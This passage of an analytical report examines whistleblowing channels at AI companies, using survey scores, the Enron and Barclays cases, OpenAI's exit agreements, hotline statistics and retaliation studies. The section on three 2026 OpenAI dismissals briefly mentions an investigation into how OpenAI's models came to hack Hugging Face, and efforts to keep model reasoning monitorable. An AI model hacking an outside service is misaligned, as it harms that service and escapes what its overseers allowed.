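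The low scores are more informative than the ranking because they recur. In both rounds, every company scored zero for watching for retaliation for a year after an investigation, for measuring how well its channel works, and for independent certification. In July, only Google scored above zero for a right of appeal. The Institute says in its summary that even the leading companies are at or near zero on both investigation standards and the governance of their systems. By July, this was true of governance but no longer of investigation standards, on which OpenAI scored 6 and Google 5.

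The survey also asked who oversees the channel. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 round, OpenAI and Google each named the board or its audit committee, the compliance or legal department, and the personnel department. xAI named only compliance or legal, and Anthropic seems to have left the question blank. In 2026 OpenAI gave much the same answer, while Anthropic appears to have named its compliance or legal department, presumably referring to its broader policy. Because the form offered "Compliance/Legal department" as a single option, a company could move its channel between compliance and legal, as OpenAI did, without changing its answer, even though that distinction matters most to a wary employee.

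Every company that answered the question about independence in either round chose the strongest option, claiming that the people who run its reporting channel can open an investigation without approval, even into senior management, and can hire outside experts. These claims may be true, but they are hard to reconcile with what employees can read. OpenAI also told the Institute that people can report to a board member or a board committee, yet the policy it gives employees lists neither, so a researcher who wanted to bypass an executive would not learn from it that they could.

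AIWI's *AI Companies*, the page for a campaign on publishing these policies, cites an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google in the bottom three. Google had the highest score of any AI company in the Institute's 2025 table, but largely because of its own answers. The two groups of evaluators may also have used different criteria or looked at different documents.

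### Whether companies should publish

AIWI's campaign, launched in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, distinguishes two levels of openness beyond stating that a policy exists. The first is publishing the policy, including procedures, timelines and who is responsible. The second is publishing results, such as how many reports the company received, how many were anonymous, how it resolved them, and what share of the people who made them later left the company.

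The argument for the first level is that outsiders can find flaws in the rules, and employees can study them without revealing their interest by asking for a copy. AIWI adds that a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets, and that companies such as ASML, Heineken and ABN Amro publish theirs. OpenAI's example supports the point about flaws, because both versions of its policy are public and anyone can see that the newer one no longer bans trying to identify anonymous reporters.

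Companies have given few reasons for refusing to publish their policies. Transformer reported that neither Meta nor Google's parent, Alphabet, responded when asked about publication, and that another AI company, which Koch declined to name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. Executives have a legitimate fear that staff will release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. OpenAI published its policy and addressed that fear by stating that confidentiality agreements still forbid employees to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. A better objection is that a company may be tempted to write a public policy for the press instead of its staff. One commenter on Anthropic's 2024 post suggested a compromise: an outside auditor could read the private policy and publish a verdict. That would be better than nothing, but a researcher considering a report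 would still not know who would open it.

No AI company has reached the second level. Anthropic has come closest by committing to internal and external reviews of compliance with its reporting policy. According to AIWI, Anthropic has also informally shared some information about use of the channel in a review with METR. By contrast, in a 2024 study that AIWI cites, 54 percent of 70 companies in the Netherlands publish statistics on their whistleblowing cases. OpenAI's Compliance team already tracks every concern it receives, so it could publish how many safety concerns it receives and how many it closed as business decisions, without identifying anyone.

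## Cases in which lawyers or accused executives handled the report

The best-documented cases in which a report accused someone powerful come from outside AI, at the energy company Enron and the bank Barclays, where investigators later reconstructed who did what. The AI cases are more recent, and what is known about them comes mostly from what the two sides have chosen to disclose.

The known cases are badly skewed toward failures, because a report that a company lawyer handles well, for example by getting a missing test done before release, doesn't lead to a hearing. A lack of known incidents is also hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute's list of publicly known incidents up to late 2025 includes none at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, which may mean that nothing went wrong there or that nobody dared to complain in public. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate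 how often recipients with a conflict of interest mishandle reports, but they are good evidence of how it happens.

### Enron and its regular law firm

Sherron Watkins, a vice president at Enron, had worked for its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. On August 15, 2001, she sent an anonymous memo to Kenneth Lay, the chairman and chief executive, questioning the company's accounting for a set of partnerships. She alleged that Fastow had used them to hide losses and raise reported profits. She soon identified herself and met Lay for about an hour.

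Lay was a poor judge of the complaint because he already had assurances that the deals were sound. Enron's in-house lawyers and accountants, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and its outside law firm, Vinson & Elkins, had all vetted them. Watkins later testified at Lay's criminal trial that he had been "a bit skeptical", the Los Angeles Times (2006) reported.

Lay ordered an investigation, but he gave it to Vinson & Elkins, with help from Andersen, so the two firms were reviewing transactions they had vetted themselves. He also limited its scope. According to PBS (2002), the law firm was to consider whether the letter contained new factual information, not to conduct a wider inquiry into Enron's accounting. The answer was almost bound to be reassuring, because the people who had approved the deals already knew most of the facts, and Watkins could be right about the accounting without telling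 them anything new.

Two months after the memo, Vinson & Elkins reported its findings in *Preliminary Investigation of Allegations of an Anonymous Employee* (2001), a letter to James Derrick, the Enron general counsel who had requested the work. Derrick headed a legal department that, by Watkins's account, had helped vet the deals. The lawyers called the transactions "creative and aggressive" but concluded that nobody had reason to think them technically inappropriate, according to CNN/Money (2002).

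Max Hendrick, a Vinson & Elkins partner who worked on the review, testified in 2006 that office gossip and the footnotes of financial reports had fuelled many of Watkins's concerns, according to Graczyk, in *Outside law firm probed complaints*. He added that the firm had found no evidence that Enron sought to retaliate against her. The point about gossip is fair, and a lawyer could also make it about the researcher's report, which relies on a colleague's remark. But footnotes are a good source for a complaint about a company's accounts.

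Enron went bankrupt less than four months after the memo. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) then examined the transactions for a special committee of Enron's board, which had a different law firm as counsel. According to a statement at a February 2002 U.S. House hearing, the report affirmed Watkins's analysis of the Raptors, one group of the disputed vehicles. Before the report appeared, nobody at Enron or Andersen had tried to address her concerns. A better review in August would probably not have saved the company, because the losses already existed, but investors might have learned of them sooner.

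Watkins met Lay twice more in late October and urged him to restate two years of income, according to the record of the U.S. House of Representatives hearing. She also spoke to an associate general counsel, the head of human resources, an Andersen partner and the managing partner of Vinson & Elkins. All of these people worked for Enron or for a firm that had vetted the deals, though a company could cite a similar list as proof that its employees have many ways to report.

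### Barclays and the search for an anonymous author

At Barclays, the lawyers and compliance staff gave the right advice, but the chief executive bypassed them. The *Final Notice* (2018) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, describes the events almost day by day.

On June 21, 2016, a member of Barclays' board received an anonymous letter signed "John Q. Public". The writer claimed to represent a shareholder and raised concerns about a recently hired executive and the hiring process. The letter also questioned what the chief executive, Jes Staley, had known about the executive at a previous employer and how he had dealt with it there. Compliance received the letter the same day, and its whistleblowing team opened a case. Three days later, a second letter raised similar concerns, from people who said they were Barclays employees.

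Staley was a subject of the complaint and a key witness, since he had instigated the hire. He nonetheless had a copy of the first letter within two days. He gave the board his own account and emailed the letter to a friend outside the bank who had worked with him and the new executive. On June 28 he asked the security department to find out who had written it. He was convinced that the letter was a malicious attack by a former colleague from outside Barclays, and he understood the whistleblowing policy to protect only employees.

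The next day the general counsel, the head of Compliance and the head of human resources met Staley. They told him that both letters might count as whistleblowing, that he should not get involved if they did, and that he should not try to find out who wrote them. He was frustrated but accepted the advice. The whistleblowing team told the security department that tracing an anonymous author was unacceptable, and the department stopped before taking any specific steps.

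Up to this point the internal process worked, partly because of lawyers. A trained team had the report within hours, and three senior people, including a lawyer, told their chief executive something he did not want to hear. A rule that kept lawyers away from every report would have excluded that lawyer.

Staley followed the advice for twelve days. On July 8, Compliance told him by telephone that the allegations about recruitment appeared to be unsubstantiated and that it would not try to identify the authors. He took this to mean that the first letter was no longer a whistleblowing case and that he could decide what to do about it. On July 11 he told the security department that he had clearance to resume the search. He did not have clearance, and he did not tell Compliance, the lawyers or the board what he was doing.

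WealthBriefing reports that an American security analyst at the bank asked police contacts for help, and they supplied the date, time, place and cost of the postage on the envelope. The security department then tried to get video footage of the purchase but gave up in early August when it could not. Staley asked whether there was any way to reply to the author, and the department told him there was not.

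By mid-September the whistleblowing team had found the allegations unsubstantiated. The board learned of the search for the letters' author only in early 2017, when it began its own investigation and told the regulators. The FCA fined Staley £321,200 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. The *Final Notice* (2018) from the PRA, the Bank of England's regulatory arm, records a fine of £321,230. The FCA found that Staley had let his interest in the complaint override his objectivity. It took no position on whether the letters were accurate and did not need to, because searching for a whistleblower deters others from reporting even if the allegations were wrong.

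New York's financial regulator fined Barclays $15 million in December 2018. According to Orrick's *NYDFS fines international bank $15 million after whistleblower investigation* (2018), the regulator found that several senior managers had failed to apply the bank's whistleblowing policy, a failure that allegedly allowed Staley to try to identify the whistleblower. The regulator's superintendent, Maria Vullo, said that actions at the top had created an atmosphere in which employees might doubt it was safe to raise concerns (quoted in Retail Banker International's *Barclays fined $15m in US for trying to identify whistleblower*).

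On July 5, between the two searches, Staley received a routine monthly report on significant whistleblowing cases. It included the cases about the two letters, summarised as allegations that "an employee" had once behaved contrary to the bank's values. Because the summary did not mention Staley, the sender could easily have missed that the letters accused him. SB 53's exception for accused officers could fail in the same way.

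The remedy British regulators imposed on Barclays is worth copying. The Bank of England announced that the bank would have to report to both regulators every year on any whistleblowing case against a senior manager and any case in which it had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The directors responsible for whistleblowing also had to attest personally that the system was sound. The requirements covered cases up to the end of 2020 and were the first of their kind for a regulated firm. SB 53 has no equivalent, but an AI company could already report both kinds of case to its board.

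### OpenAI's exit agreements

An employee deciding whether to report a concern will also think about what happens if the report goes badly and they have to leave. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* describes the exit agreements that departing OpenAI employees faced until May 2024, which permanently barred them from criticising the company. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, risked losing vested equity, meaning shares or similar interests they had already earned.

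Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. He said the equity he gave up was about 85 percent of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued that equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wanted to remain free to criticise the company, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say.

The agreements also forbade people to acknowledge that the agreements existed. This made the terms hard to challenge, because signers could not warn former colleagues or find out whether others objected. Such terms appear to have been in use since 2017, but outsiders did not know their scope until Kokotajlo described his refusal and the news site Vox investigated.

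An internal complaint probably would not have worked. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said he had not known about the provisions on taking back equity, but Vox reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had known of and approved them. If Vox was right, an employee who took the matter to the top would have been complaining to the people who had approved the provisions. Even if Altman was right, the internal channels look weak, because the chief executive did not know about a threat his company was making to departing staff.

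OpenAI had opened its anonymous hotline in April 2024, so for a few weeks it was inviting employees to raise concerns while threatening, in its exit terms, to penalize them for criticizing the company after they left. The day after Vox reported on the terms, Altman said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then promised to drop the non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreement and to release former employees from them, unless the obligation was mutual. According to AIWI, more than 500 people may have signed, and five have disclosed that the company released them.

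No authority is known to have decided whether the agreements were lawful. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally restricted workers from speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. SEC rules prohibit agreements that discourage people from going to regulators. Senator Grassley said that OpenAI's practices appeared to have a chilling effect on whistleblowers. Five senators also wrote to Altman, but they could only ask for answers. AIWI found no public sign that the SEC acted on the complaint.

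### Three dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

In the most recent AI case, which is also the hardest to judge, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around October 1, 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation into how its models came to hack Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

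OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The three fired researchers say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, which OpenAI disputes, according to Huo's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI has not published the specific reasons for the dismissals. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

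According to Forlini, Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Wang says the company's reason was her access to an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety bodies, says she had received the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. The letter says that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' written reasoning readable enough to monitor. According to the letter, he discussed this with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

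The three have an obvious interest in being believed, but their account is detailed enough for OpenAI to rebut. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish personnel findings, and an employee who raises safety concerns can also mishandle confidential information. No court or agency is known to have ruled on the dispute, so it can't be counted as proven retaliation.

The case still matters for the design of a channel, partly because of how the three had been raising their concerns. They describe open disagreement and conversations with managers, executives and outside experts, but mention no formal report through the company's hotline. Most safety work gets done through such informal exchanges, which are usually faster than a formal report. But if the relationship sours, approval given in conversation is hard to prove. Also, although OpenAI had invited METR in, METR does not fit any of the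 four kinds of recipient that SB 53's ban on retaliation covers.

If Wang's account is accurate, she reported her own mistake at once, as any security policy should require, and was dismissed for the access problem she reported. Korbak and colleagues also mention a rumour that one of them had shared a board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never put to them. Whoever is right about the conduct, colleagues who see people escorted out without a clear explanation will have trouble working out what they can safely say. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help even if every dismissal was justified.

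### How a conflict of interest changes what happens to a report

The simplest problem is that the recipient is judging their own decision, and they may dismiss a report in good faith. Staley seems to have sincerely believed the letters were malicious, and Lay could point to the approval of two reputable firms. In the running example, the executive might honestly think the skipped test was redundant and so read the researcher's report as a misunderstanding. A rule that takes the decision away from the recipient would cover all of these people, who would escape a rule against *knowingly* burying reports.

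The same pattern appears in the lawsuit against xAI, if the allegations are true. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that Devin Kim says he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in the chatbot Grok. He alleges that the co-founder who rejected his safety proposals also fired him.

An accused executive can also narrow the investigation, as Lay did when he limited his law firm to new facts. An AI company could do this by investigating only a proper-sounding question, such as whether the published framework strictly required the test. Companies have to limit investigations, or every complaint about one test would become an audit of the whole safety programme. But someone the report does not implicate should set the limit, and the researcher should be able to see it. The company could easily state the question under investigation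 in SB 53's monthly updates, so that the researcher can object in the first month if it is the wrong one.

Sometimes the person who reports a problem becomes the subject of the inquiry. Barclays is the clearest case. A harsher one occurred at Alibaba, a Chinese company that develops AI, though the complaint was unrelated to AI. In 2021 an employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault after the company had ignored her internal complaints. According to the Future of Life Institute, Alibaba dismissed the manager and, three months after she went public, dismissed her too for "spreading false information". A vice president who had resigned over the scandal then sued her for defamation, denying that he had ignored her complaint.

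A company can't promise that reporting will excuse misconduct, because some employees would then file a report whenever they expected to be disciplined. But it can control the order of events and who is involved. Barclays had a sensible policy, which Staley disregarded, of allowing attempts to identify an anonymous reporter only after the whistleblowing team had found the allegations both false and malicious. An AI company could apply the same order to named reporters by having people with no stake in the report examine any charge against the reporter, and by letting the reporter respond before they decide.

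Subordinates rarely check up on a superior. The security staff at Barclays knew the search was forbidden because the whistleblowing team had told them. According to WealthBriefing, their chief had also heard from the general counsel and the head of human resources that the letter was a whistleblowing case. They still went ahead when the chief executive said he had clearance. A call to Compliance would have shown that he was mistaken, but it takes some courage to check a chief executive's word with another department.

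Compliance had the same weakness to a lesser degree. It knew that Staley was a subject of the complaint but briefed him on the investigation before the investigation was finished, and he acted on a misunderstanding that arose from that briefing. Compliance may simply have found the request hard to refuse.

Rules can make such refusals easier by making them routine. If the security department had needed written clearance from Compliance to trace any anonymous letter, its staff could have asked Staley for that clearance without accusing him of anything, and the second search would probably have ended on July 11. At an AI company, a similar rule would require the staff who control access logs, message archives and web form records to get written permission from the channel owner before searching those records to identify someone who filed a report, no matter who requested the search. The channel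 owner would have to report the request to a director who took no part in the disputed decision.

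## What surveys, hotline records and retaliation claims show

Estimating how often a conflict of interest derails a report requires more than a handful of cases. The main larger sources are hotline logs, employee surveys and court decisions about retaliation, but each leaves some people out. Hotline logs omit people who stayed silent, court decisions omit people who never sued, and lists of well-known whistleblowers omit almost everyone whose employer quietly fixed the problem.

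### Whether busier hotlines mean less trouble

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms, using records from a company that supplies such systems. According to AIWI, which cites the study in its campaign, firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits.

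*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an earlier version of the two researchers' study, with data on over 900 companies. They measured how actively each company used its internal reporting system, partly by counting reports, and compared this with its later legal troubles. An increase in use of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely companies vary) was associated with 3.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9 percent less in settlements the following year. Over three years, the differences grew to 6.9 percent and 20.4 percent. More active use was not associated with more reports to regulators.

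Stubben and Welch think that every firm has problems, and that the number of reports mostly reflects how well management hears about those problems in time to act. These results undercut a common fear among executives that more reports mean more misconduct. If that were the main explanation, companies with busy hotlines would face more lawsuits.

That may be right, but a correlation can't establish it. The active users were also older and more profitable, and in a subsample of large companies, those with weaker corporate governance used their systems less. A well-governed company might attract fewer lawsuits even if nobody used its hotline. Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing Can Signal That Your Firm Is Doing Something Right* quotes the explanation that larger and more profitable firms have more money to spend on governance, including hotlines. Stubben and Welch had the same difficulty interpreting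 their accounting results. Companies that showed more signs of managing their reported earnings used their hotlines less, which could mean that hotlines discourage the practice or that such companies prefer not to advertise them.

A more convincing study would compare companies required by law to open a reporting channel with similar companies that were exempt. The European directive's threshold of 50 workers might allow this, since a firm with 52 workers is probably much like a firm with 48 in most other ways.

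Even if the study had shown causation, its findings would apply only partly to AI. The reports it covers concern harassment, theft, accounting and workplace safety, and the researchers counted harm that cost the company money in court. A company that skipped testing whether its model could help someone make biological weapons might never be sued over it. A company could also have a busy hotline, full of complaints about managers and expenses, that no employee would use to accuse the chief executive.

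### What becomes of a report

NAVEX, the hotline provider that Anthropic uses, publishes annual benchmarks from its customers' records. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports from 2025, at 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees. *Benchmarking* (Morrison, 2026) points out that these organisations all received at least ten reports that year. The sample therefore leaves out the channels with the fewest reports, which may include the ones that employees trust least.

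| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.57 | 1.65 |
| Share of reports that were anonymous | 54% | 55% |
| Share of anonymous reports whose author came back to follow up | 26% | 31% |
| Share of reports substantiated, at least in part | 46% | 44% |
| Days to close a case | 21 | 28 |
| Share of retaliation reports substantiated | 18% | 16% |
| Days to close a retaliation case | 32 | 35 |

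For most of these figures, NAVEX calculates a value for each organisation and reports the median, so that a few very large customers do not dominate the result. The exception is the share of retaliation reports that were substantiated, which NAVEX calculates from all the reports pooled together.

At the typical organisation, 55 percent of reports are anonymous. Across all reports combined, the share is only about 28 percent, estimated by weighting NAVEX's anonymity rate for each type of report by how common that type is. Larger organisations tend to have lower anonymity rates, and they supply many of the reports.

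Other vendors report a similar trend. Safecall (2026) puts anonymous reports at 56 percent of its cases, up since 2019, though this figure seems to be pooled, so it may be close to NAVEX's median only by coincidence. The law firm Littler cites a third vendor, Ethico, which in 2026 found a 5 percent drop in reporters who gave their names, the largest reversal in its records. Gregory Keating, a lawyer at Littler, expects anonymous reporting to keep rising because of job insecurity and fear of retaliation. All three vendors sell reporting systems, so NAVEX's judgement that such systems "remain strong" should be treated with some caution, though the vendors have less reason to distort the raw counts.

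Companies substantiated 50 percent of named reports in 2025 but only 34 percent of anonymous ones. Difficulty following up is a likelier explanation than dishonesty among anonymous reporters. Investigators can ask a named person what they meant, but they usually can't ask an anonymous one, because in about two thirds of anonymous cases at the typical organisation the reporter never returned to the system. Some may have feared that logging in again would expose them, and others may have lost the access code.

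This is a practical problem for SB 53, because an anonymous researcher will see the monthly update the Act requires only if they come back to read it. A company that wants its process to work should explain, when someone submits a report, how and when to check for a reply.

A deeper weakness of the substantiation rates is that the company decides which reports count as substantiated. If an implicated executive closes a complaint as baseless, the benchmark counts it as unsubstantiated, just as it would a false one. This makes the 16 percent rate for retaliation hard to interpret. Retaliation is difficult to prove because it depends on a manager's motive, and some employees who complain of it are surely mistaken. But a company that finds retaliation also creates evidence against itself. NAVEX sensibly advises boards to look closely at the gap between this rate and the overall one, although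 its data can't explain the gap.

Speed is easier to measure, and the figures suggest that internal processes are often too slow for urgent warnings. At half of the organisations, the typical case took 28 days or longer to close. None of NAVEX's 24 categories is specific to AI. The nearest is probably product quality and safety, which made up 0.69 percent of reports and had a typical closing time of 36 days. At that pace, a researcher who reported a missing test a week before a release would get an answer about a month after the release.

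A fast closure can also be misleading. NAVEX warns that when a company closes a case on the day it arrives, it has often just referred it to another department, where the investigation continues out of sight. An AI company that forwarded every safety concern to its testing team could report very short closing times without learning what the team did next.

Soltes's study of corporate hotlines, *The Difficulty of Being Good*, found that little beyond anecdotes was broadly known about how well they work. The benchmarks have done little to change this. They show what companies do with the reports they receive, but not how many people had something to report and kept quiet.

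### What AI employees say about their channels

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies, and reports that a large share did not know about their company's internal reporting channel or did not understand it. In AIWI's anonymous survey, one respondent felt poorly informed about the company's procedures and uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected that using the official channel would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". AIWI concludes that AI employees suspect a report would be useless, or even a trap.

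According to at least one former insider, managers would automatically learn who had taken training on the reporting process. If so, the company had made it risky even to find out how to report, and no rule about the channel itself would have helped. Requiring every employee to take the training would solve the problem, because managers could then infer nothing from attendance.

AIWI gives no sample size for either the interviews or the survey, so "a large share" could mean eight people out of twelve or eighty out of a hundred. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower support group are also more likely than their colleagues to have a grievance. The quotations are good evidence that some employees distrust their channels, and of their reasons, but they can't show how common the distrust is or whether it is stronger at one company than at another.

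A more systematic survey is under way for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI designed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The questions cover the barriers to speaking up, the channels people know of, and how companies evaluate concerns. All are optional, including the one about the respondent's employer.

The survey's design shows how hard it is to study people who fear exposure. To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits through verified entry points, asks trivia that only an insider would know, and checks for odd patterns in how people complete the form. It promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on survey completion, and a wary engineer may well notice the contradiction. AIWI plans to publish a report without comparing or ranking companies. This should encourage candid answers, but readers will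 probably not learn whether employees trust OpenAI's compliance team more than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

AIWI has also collected 22 cases from AI and large technology companies, chosen from more than 70. Six involve named whistleblowers, all of whom tried internal channels before going outside. The other sixteen involve insiders who spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI writes that in each of these sixteen, the internal channel did not exist for that concern, was inadequate, or was part of the problem. This may be true, but AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies. Choosing insiders who went to journalists also makes this finding more likely, because an insider whose company listened would have had little reason to talk to one.

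### Whistleblowers whose names are known

To rely less on anecdotes, Beri and Baker (2026) built a dataset for *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one by the Government Accountability Project and one on Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They spent 1.5 to 3 hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work.

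Only four of the 30 whistleblowers, or 13 percent, sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and 20 to 30 percent lost their jobs unjustly. Some cases were unclear because information was missing, so the lower figures assume that none of those cases involved retaliation and the higher figures assume that all of them did. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83 percent had reported externally by their last report.

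Beri and Baker acknowledge that their random sample came from a list of famous people, and they warn that their anonymity figure of 13 percent probably does not hold for whistleblowers in general. People who stay anonymous rarely become well known, so a list like this would tend to leave them out. NAVEX's records support the warning, since even the pooled share of anonymous reports is about twice as high.

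Public lists of cases probably also overstate retaliation, because a dismissal is more newsworthy than a report that was received well. They probably overstate how often whistleblowers turn to outside recipients too, because if the first manager fixes the problem, there is no second report and the case never reaches a public list. Beri and Baker reply that earlier research on less famous whistleblowers found the same movement outward, which makes the pattern more believable but doesn't support the exact percentages.

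In at least 40 percent of the cases, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on the report, and in at least 43 percent, the whistleblower had feared retaliation. These figures cover only people who went ahead anyway, and colleagues who stayed silent may have had stronger doubts. A confidentiality rule addresses only the fear of retaliation. To address the doubt, a company would need to show that earlier reports changed something, for example by publishing statistics on outcomes, which no AI company yet does.

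### Where the 90 percent figure comes from

Advocates often warn AI employees that over 90 percent of retaliation cases involve people who reported internally. AIWI repeated the figure in January 2026 and added that raising a concern internally may increase the risk. In December 2025, it wrote that 95 percent of the retaliation cases "documented by the SEC" involved people who first reported internally.

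For a working paper, Stephen Kohn and his colleagues read court decisions from 2010 to 2018 under the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts and found 102 in which the record made clear how the employee had reported. In 91 percent of these cases, the employee alleged retaliation solely for an internal report, in 5 percent solely for a report to the government, and in 4 percent for both. Their law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, announced the paper in *Vast Majority of Corporate Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Stem from Internal Disclosures* (2024), and Kohn, Petit and colleagues summarise it in *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*.

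Nineteen of the employees had won a ruling that the retaliation was illegal, and 18 of those (95 percent) had reported only internally. AIWI's other figure may come from this result. If so, the cases came from court decisions, not from the SEC's files.

Kohn and colleagues' data do not support their claim that internal reporters face *higher rates* of retaliation. Calculating a rate requires the total number of people who reported internally, whether or not they suffered retaliation, and court decisions do not provide that total.

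An invented example shows the error. Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing, 900 of them first to someone inside the company and 100 straight to a regulator, and 20 percent of each group suffers retaliation. Of the 200 victims, 180 (90 percent) reported internally, even though the two routes were equally dangerous.

In the actual court cases, internal-only reports outnumber external-only reports by about 18 to 1. If employees in general also report internally 18 times as often, the two routes carry the same risk of retaliation. If the ratio among employees is 9 to 1, internal reporting is twice as risky, and if it is 36 to 1, half as risky. Nobody appears to have measured that ratio. The calculation also assumes that victims from both groups are equally likely to sue and to get a written decision. That is doubtful for these years, because courts still disagreed about whether Dodd-Frank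 protected internal reporters at all and so had a particular reason to write about them.

AIWI also cites a simplified version of an SEC statistic, that three quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2021 had first tried to resolve the matter internally. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Program 2021 Annual Report to Congress* (2021), about 60 percent of that year's 108 award recipients were current or former insiders. More than 75 percent *of those insiders* had either raised the concern internally or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew about it. That is a little under half of all recipients, or about 50 people, and some of them may never have reported anything internally.

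The recipients also had a reason to mention any internal report, since the SEC can increase an award for it. And because awards went only to people who contacted the SEC, the statistic omits everyone who reported only internally. Still, it makes it plausible that most insiders try the company first. If they do, most victims of retaliation will be internal reporters no matter which route is safer. The two figures that AIWI uses as evidence that internal channels are both popular and dangerous may then be evidence only that they are popular.

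Estimating how often employees face retaliation for reporting misconduct requires a survey that asks a general sample of them whether they reported anything and what happened next. In one such survey, the National Business Ethics Survey, 21 percent of those who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The SEC Whistleblower Program Year in Review*. The survey is more than a decade old and relies on employees' own judgement of what counts as retaliation. But it is a better guide to the risk for an ordinary employee who reports misconduct than the 57 to 67 percent among famous whistleblowers or the 90 percent figure, which doesn't measure risk.

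This evidence doesn't prove that internal reporting is safe. An employer can only punish a whistleblower it knows about, and the SEC must protect a whistleblower's identity, so a confidential report to a regulator could well be safer. Kohn and colleagues suggest this when they credit Dodd-Frank's anonymity provisions with reducing retaliation. A researcher who accuses a senior executive also takes a larger risk than someone who reports a colleague's expenses, and an average over all reports would hide that difference. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before making a serious report is sound even without the 90 percent figure.

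Kohn's firm represents whistleblowers, and Kohn chairs the board of the National Whistleblower Center, which advises insiders to be wary of channels run by company lawyers. The 90 percent figure and that advice therefore come from closely connected people and are not independent warnings.

### No figures on who owns the channel

None of these sources compares reporting channels by who runs them. NAVEX sorts its figures by company size, report type and whether the company is public or private, but not by whether lawyers, compliance staff or a board committee receive the reports. Stubben and Welch measured how much companies used their systems. Beri and Baker, like Kohn and colleagues, distinguished internal from external recipients. The Future of Life Institute asked AI companies who oversees their channels, but combined compliance and legal into a single answer option.

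There is therefore no direct observational evidence that employees report less, or fare worse, when company lawyers run the channel. The claim is a reasonable inference from the lawyers' professional duties, a few cases and what some employees say they fear, and anyone who tells a court or a legislature that such channels deter reports should present it that way. Nor does the missing comparison show that having lawyers run the channel is harmless. The inference is stronger for an implicated executive, who has a plain interest in the outcome, than for a lawyer, who may be the person telling the executive to stop, as Barclays' general counsel did.

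NAVEX could easily collect the data by asking each customer which department receives its reports and whom the head of that department answers to. It could then compare how often employees report a senior executive, how many give their names, and how many anonymous reporters follow up on their reports. Companies that put lawyers in charge may differ in other ways, such as facing more lawsuits, so the best evidence would come from companies that moved the process to a different department and changed nothing else. OpenAI nearly fits, having moved its process from Legal to Compliance in January 2026, but it introduced new deadlines at the same time and has published no figures from before or after.

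## Experiments on who receives a report and how it is received

Researchers can use an experiment to separate the effect of who runs a reporting channel from the effects of other differences between companies, which they can't do with hotline records. They write two versions of a workplace story that differ in only one feature, such as who runs the hotline, and give each participant one version at random. Participants then rate how likely they, or the character in the story, would be to report. If the two groups' average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the feature caused the difference.

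An experiment could describe a missing safety test to two groups, telling one that the web form for reporting it goes to the legal department and the other that it goes to a separate compliance department. This would directly and inexpensively test LawAI's worry about SB 53, but no published experiment is known to have made the comparison. Most existing experiments come from accounting, where the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave academics a reason to study anonymous hotlines. They vary whether the hotline is internal or external, what the company promises, or whether the person reporting gives a name.

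### What stated intentions can show

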